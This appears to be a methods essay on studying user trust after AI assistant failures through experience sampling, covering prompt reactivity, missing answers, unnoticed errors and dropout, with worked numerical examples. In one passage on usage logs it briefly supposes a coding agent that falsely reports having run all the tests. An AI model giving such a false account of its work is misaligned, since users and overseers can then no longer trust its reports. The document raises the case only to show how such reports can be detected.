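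Most experiments on reactivity vary the number of prompts, on the assumption that more prompts should change people more. Eisele, Vachon and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*, randomly assigned 151 students to three, six or nine questionnaires a day for 14 days. Positive feelings and emotional awareness both declined over the study, but the number of prompts made no significant difference to either decline. Awareness fell from an estimated 3.76 to 3.49 on a seven-point scale, yet 32 of the 50 students interviewed afterwards said taking part had made them more aware of their emotions. Perhaps students who paid closer attention to their feelings also judged their own awareness more strictly. Most interviewees said they had not changed their routine, although one had put off swimming to avoid missing a prompt.

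Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024), in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, sent 313 students either three or nine prompts a day for a week. Three times a day, all of them rated how easily and confidently they could identify their mood. These ratings rose by an estimated 0.03 points a day on a seven-point scale with three prompts and by 0.06 with nine. The difference was not significant, but its confidence interval (−0.01 to 0.07) is compatible with a rise about three times as fast in the nine-prompt group. In earlier experiments they summarise, the number of prompts did not affect changes in pain or the desire to smoke. In another, its effect on happiness depended on how depressed or neurotic people were.

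These results are only mildly reassuring for research on AI failures. Everyone in the two student experiments received at least three prompts a day, so if three are enough to change people, comparing three with nine could easily miss the effect. The questions were also about mood. Asking whether an AI has made a mistake could affect people more, because it gives them a reason to reread its answer.

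Eisele and colleagues also found that, as the days passed, the students' ratings varied less and pleasant events became less strongly associated with positive feelings. If trust ratings follow the same pattern, a failure in the second week will appear to damage trust less than an identical one in the first. Researchers who plant failures can spread them evenly over the study and check whether the estimated effect shrinks as the study goes on.

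### What a group without prompts can show

Researchers could test whether prompts change people by randomly assigning some users to receive none. All users would rate their trust at the start and end of the study, and the software would log everyone's use. A third group could receive one prompt a day, to test whether fewer prompts reduce the effect.

If final trust ratings have a standard deviation of 20, a study would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. Adjusting for starting ratings cuts this to about 130 if their correlation with final ratings is 0.7. Even 130 per group is far more than most studies of this kind recruit, which may help explain why so few include such a group.

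A more direct test would be to plant the same failures in every group and use logs to count how often users repeat or correct their requests. Suppose users react to 40% of the failures without prompts and 55% with them. If these reactions are a fair guide to noticing, and each noticed failure lowers trust by 8 points, the average loss is 3.2 points without prompts (0.40 × 8) and 4.4 with them (0.55 × 8). The prompted group's ratings would then overstate the loss in ordinary use by more than a third.

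A design that needs fewer resources compares people with themselves. *Intensive Longitudinal Methods in Work and Organizational Psychology* (Sonnentag, Neumer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by the same researchers, who left questions about planning out of the morning survey on some days. They found some evidence that asking about planning affected what people did later that day. A study of AI could leave out the failure question on randomly chosen days and see whether users check less of the AI's work. But the habit of checking may carry over to days without the question, which would hide part of the effect.

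Comparing behaviour before and after the study is less informative. In *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age*, participants' phone time did not change significantly from before the prompts to afterwards, but they could have used their phones differently while the prompts were arriving.

Including a group without prompts lets researchers test whether prompts change what people do and how much they trust the assistant at the end. However large that group is, researchers still can't learn how its members feel a minute after a failure without prompting them.

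### Late and missing answers

The best-known evidence on late answers comes from paper diaries. Stone and colleagues (2002), in *Patient non-compliance with paper diaries*, concluded that patients often wrote several entries at once instead of at the set times. *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003) gives the figures. Patients with chronic pain had to record their pain three times a day for 21 days. One group used a paper diary in a binder that electronically recorded when it was opened. These patients handed in cards for 90% of the set times but had completed only 11% on time. On 32% of the days they didn't open the binder at all, yet they handed in more than 90% of the cards due on those days.

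Patients with an electronic diary completed 94% of their entries on time. That diary also had features to encourage prompt answers, so the time stamp alone does not explain the difference. Three of the researchers, including one of the company's founders, had ties to a company that supplied electronic diaries, but those ties do not account for the unopened binders.

A phone app records when someone submits an answer, so a participant can't pass off an entry from Sunday night as one from Tuesday morning. But the time stamp does not show when the failure happened. If a user reports at 6 p.m. that an assistant failed "just now" when it failed at lunch, a researcher needs the usage log to spot the delay.

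Missing answers are harder to deal with. Sonnentag and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, each covering nearly 500 studies, in which participants answered an average of 77% and 79% of prompts. Individual studies vary widely. *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* reports a rate of 63% among 626 people in four European countries. *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study of Undergraduate Alcohol Drinkers* (Howard and Lamb, 2023) reports that the rate fell from 89% to 70%.

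Published compliance rates can also be too high. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research Among Adolescents* found that 13 of 48 studies had dropped some participants from the analysis, often for answering too few prompts. The rates also leave out everyone who refused to take part. In *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Drexl, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies of children and adolescents, 67% of those invited agreed to take part and participants answered 72% of prompts. Multiplying the two suggests that researchers obtained roughly 48% of the answers they would have had if everyone invited had joined and answered every prompt.

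### How missing answers bias the effect of a failure

The response rate matters less than which answers are missing. In this invented example, an assistant fails 200 times and the researcher sends a trust question shortly after each failure:

| Type of failure | Questions sent | Average trust | Share answered | Answers received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 100 | 65 | 90% | 90 |
| Leaves the user busy or angry | 100 | 45 | 40% | 40 |

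Average trust after a failure is really 55, but the 130 answers average 58.8. If trust averages 70 after ordinary requests, the researcher will report that a failure lowers it by 11.2 points instead of 15.

The bias can also run the other way. Angry users may be eager to complain, while those with a minor problem may not bother. Swapping the two response rates in the table gives an average answer of 51.2 and an apparent drop of 18.8 points. The overall response rate is 65% in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from it whether the measured drop is too large or too small.

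People seem to skip some kinds of moment more than others. *Identifying Occasion-Level Predictors of Momentary Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment* describes a two-week study in which 205 people later answered questions about the prompts they had missed. They were most likely to respond when their stress, time pressure and mood were at typical levels, and when they were at home or alone. Their accounts of the missed moments came from memory, but Reiter and Schoedel (2023), in *Never miss a beep*, reached a similar conclusion using data on 592 people, some of it from phone sensors. They could predict whether someone would answer a given prompt, which would be impossible if people missed prompts purely by chance.

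Which prompts people skip may also change during a study. *Detecting participation effects in ESM / EMA research*, a blog post from the makers of the survey app m-Path, gives the example of people who at first answer prompts during stressful moments but later skip them. Their recorded stress then falls even if their lives are no calmer. In a study of AI, similar skipping could look like a recovery of trust.

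Researchers can check for some of this bias. If they know from logs or planted failures when the assistant failed, they can compare response rates after failures and after ordinary requests. A rate of 65% after failures and 80% otherwise would suggest that failures are underrepresented in the answers. Researchers can also ask people why they missed prompts. For *In the moment, out of reach*, researchers sent adolescents a questionnaire each morning about which of the previous day's prompts they had missed and why. Users of an AI system could report whether it had failed just before each prompt they missed. Their answers would rely on recall, but only of the previous day.

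The researcher can also test how much the result depends on the missing answers. In the example above, she could assume that the 70 missing ratings would have averaged 10 points lower than those she received. The estimated drop would then be 14.7 points, close to the true 15. She can't confirm that assumption from the answers she has, but she can report the drop under several assumptions and check whether her conclusion holds.

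*Side Effects of Experience-Sampling Protocols* reports a four-week experiment with 395 people. Participants answered more surveys, but answered them later, when the surveys did not arrive directly after they unlocked their phones. The states they reported did not differ between the schedules. A delay may matter more in studies of trust after an AI failure, because the AI's next good answer could already have repaired some of the damage.

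### Failures that users don't notice

Better survey prompts can't get people to report errors they haven't noticed. The respondent who had ChatGPT summarise many texts had not known that it could invent things, and apparently still did not know whether any of the summaries were wrong. If asked a minute after each summary, this person would probably have said every time that nothing had gone wrong. Another 14% of the users surveyed by Ryser and colleagues were unsure whether they had ever come across a hallucination.

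An unnoticed failure can do harm without lowering trust. If a summary leaves out an important exception, a student who relies on it may lose marks, but her trust falls only if she learns that the summary was wrong. It may even rise, because an unnoticed failure looks like a success. Participants in Yang and colleagues' picture experiment always learned whether their final choice was right. Without that feedback, some wrong recommendations might have raised trust as much as correct ones.

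Usage logs can expose some of these failures. If a coding agent reports that it ran all the tests but its log contains no test run, software can detect the false report without asking the user. Logs are less helpful when an AI summarizes a text, because someone still has to compare the logged summary with the original.

That is a job for experts, who could check a random sample of outputs. They make mistakes too. At the rates in *EduPanel* (44% of planted errors flagged, and 10% of correct ratings), experts who checked 1,000 outputs of which 100 were wrong would flag 134, and only 44 of those would be real errors. Planting known errors among the outputs allows a correction:

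share flagged = *r* × 0.44 + (1 − *r*) × 0.10

Here *r* is the true error rate. With 13.4% flagged, *r* is 10%, the correct figure. The correction gives the number of errors but does not show which flagged outputs are wrong. An expert may also not know what the user wanted. She can spot a false date in a summary but miss that the user wanted a different chapter summarized.

Researchers can learn more by telling the user about the error later and asking her to rate her trust again. If her rating falls from 70 to 55, the failure did not affect her trust while it was hidden, but learning about it lowered her trust by 15 points. Part of that drop may come from how she found out, since an error may seem more serious when a researcher points it out than when she notices it herself. Disclosure also affects every later rating, as shown by the respondent who came to doubt all of ChatGPT's past answers.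 Researchers should therefore wait until the end of the study to disclose the error, unless it could do harm before then.

Asking people how carefully they check a model's output is no substitute for observing them. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of users said they always verified the output, but some of them also admitted to relying on the model's summaries uncritically.

### Users who stop using the system

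Mittal and colleagues' survey missed people who had already given up their AI agents. A study that follows users over time can lose such people partway through, which can make trust seem to recover. Suppose an assistant fails 100 users in the same week. Twenty rate their trust at 30 and quit, while the other 80 rate it at 60 and continue. The average is 54. If only those 80 answer the following week and their ratings haven't changed, the average rises to 60, and trust seems to have recovered by 6 points.

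The first remedy is to keep participants in the study after they stop using the assistant. Researchers should still ask them questions, such as whether they have used it today, what they used instead and how much they would trust it with the same task now. Missed prompts may also help researchers identify who is likely to drop out. In *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age*, people who did not complete the follow-up a month later had answered 54% of the earlier prompts, compared with 76% for those who did. Phoning people when they start missing prompts might keep some of them in the study.

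This doesn't help with people who quit before the study began. Drexl notes that refusal to take part is the hardest kind of missing data to examine, because researchers often know nothing about the people who refuse. Researchers who recruit only current users know just as little about those who left earlier. A company could help by inviting new customers to join the study when they sign up, or by contacting customers who have cancelled, although those who cancelled would have to rely on memory.

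Researchers can also use logs to measure how long people stay away after a failure. Some people will not have returned when the study ends, so researchers know only that these people stayed away longer than the time observed. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study time until death or relapse, can include these incomplete records.

Suppose 100 users stop using an assistant after a failure, and 40 return within a week. Of the 60 still away, 20 joined the study late, so their logs end after that week. The researcher follows the other 40 for a second week, and 10 return while 30 (75%) stay away. The estimated share still away after two weeks is therefore 75% of 60%, or 45%, which means an estimated 55% have returned. Leaving out the 20 late joiners would give 62.5% (50 of 80), and assuming they never returned would give 50%. The 55% estimate assumes that the late joiners would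 have returned at the same rate as the other 40, which is reasonable if their logs end only because of when they joined. It would be a poor assumption for people who withdrew because they were fed up with the assistant.

People also stop using an assistant when they go on holiday or finish a project, so the return times need a comparison. With planted failures, researchers can compare how long people take to use the assistant again after a failure and after a randomly chosen ordinary request. They should count a return to the same kind of task separately from a return to the product, because people often stop using the assistant only for the kind of task that went wrong, as Baughan and colleagues' interviewees did. Some people will return only because their employer requires it, and a short question on the day they come back could identify them.

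### When one remedy makes another problem worse

Time stamps largely prevent backdated entries, and continued follow-up can recover many of the people who quit during a study. For the other problems, a remedy for one can make another worse. A morning questionnaire about missed prompts gives participants one more reason to think about failures. Access to full usage logs helps researchers find unnoticed errors and trace people who quit, but it may deter people who worry about privacy, and those people may trust AI less than the ones who agree to share their logs.

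Researchers can limit the conflict by giving different participants different tasks. With 400 users, a researcher might send prompts to 270, only collect logs from the other 130, and ask everyone to rate their trust at the start and end. She could send the morning questionnaire to a random half of the prompted group to see whether it changes their answers. After the end rating, she could tell participants in both groups about errors that experts had found in their logs, then ask them to rate their trust again.
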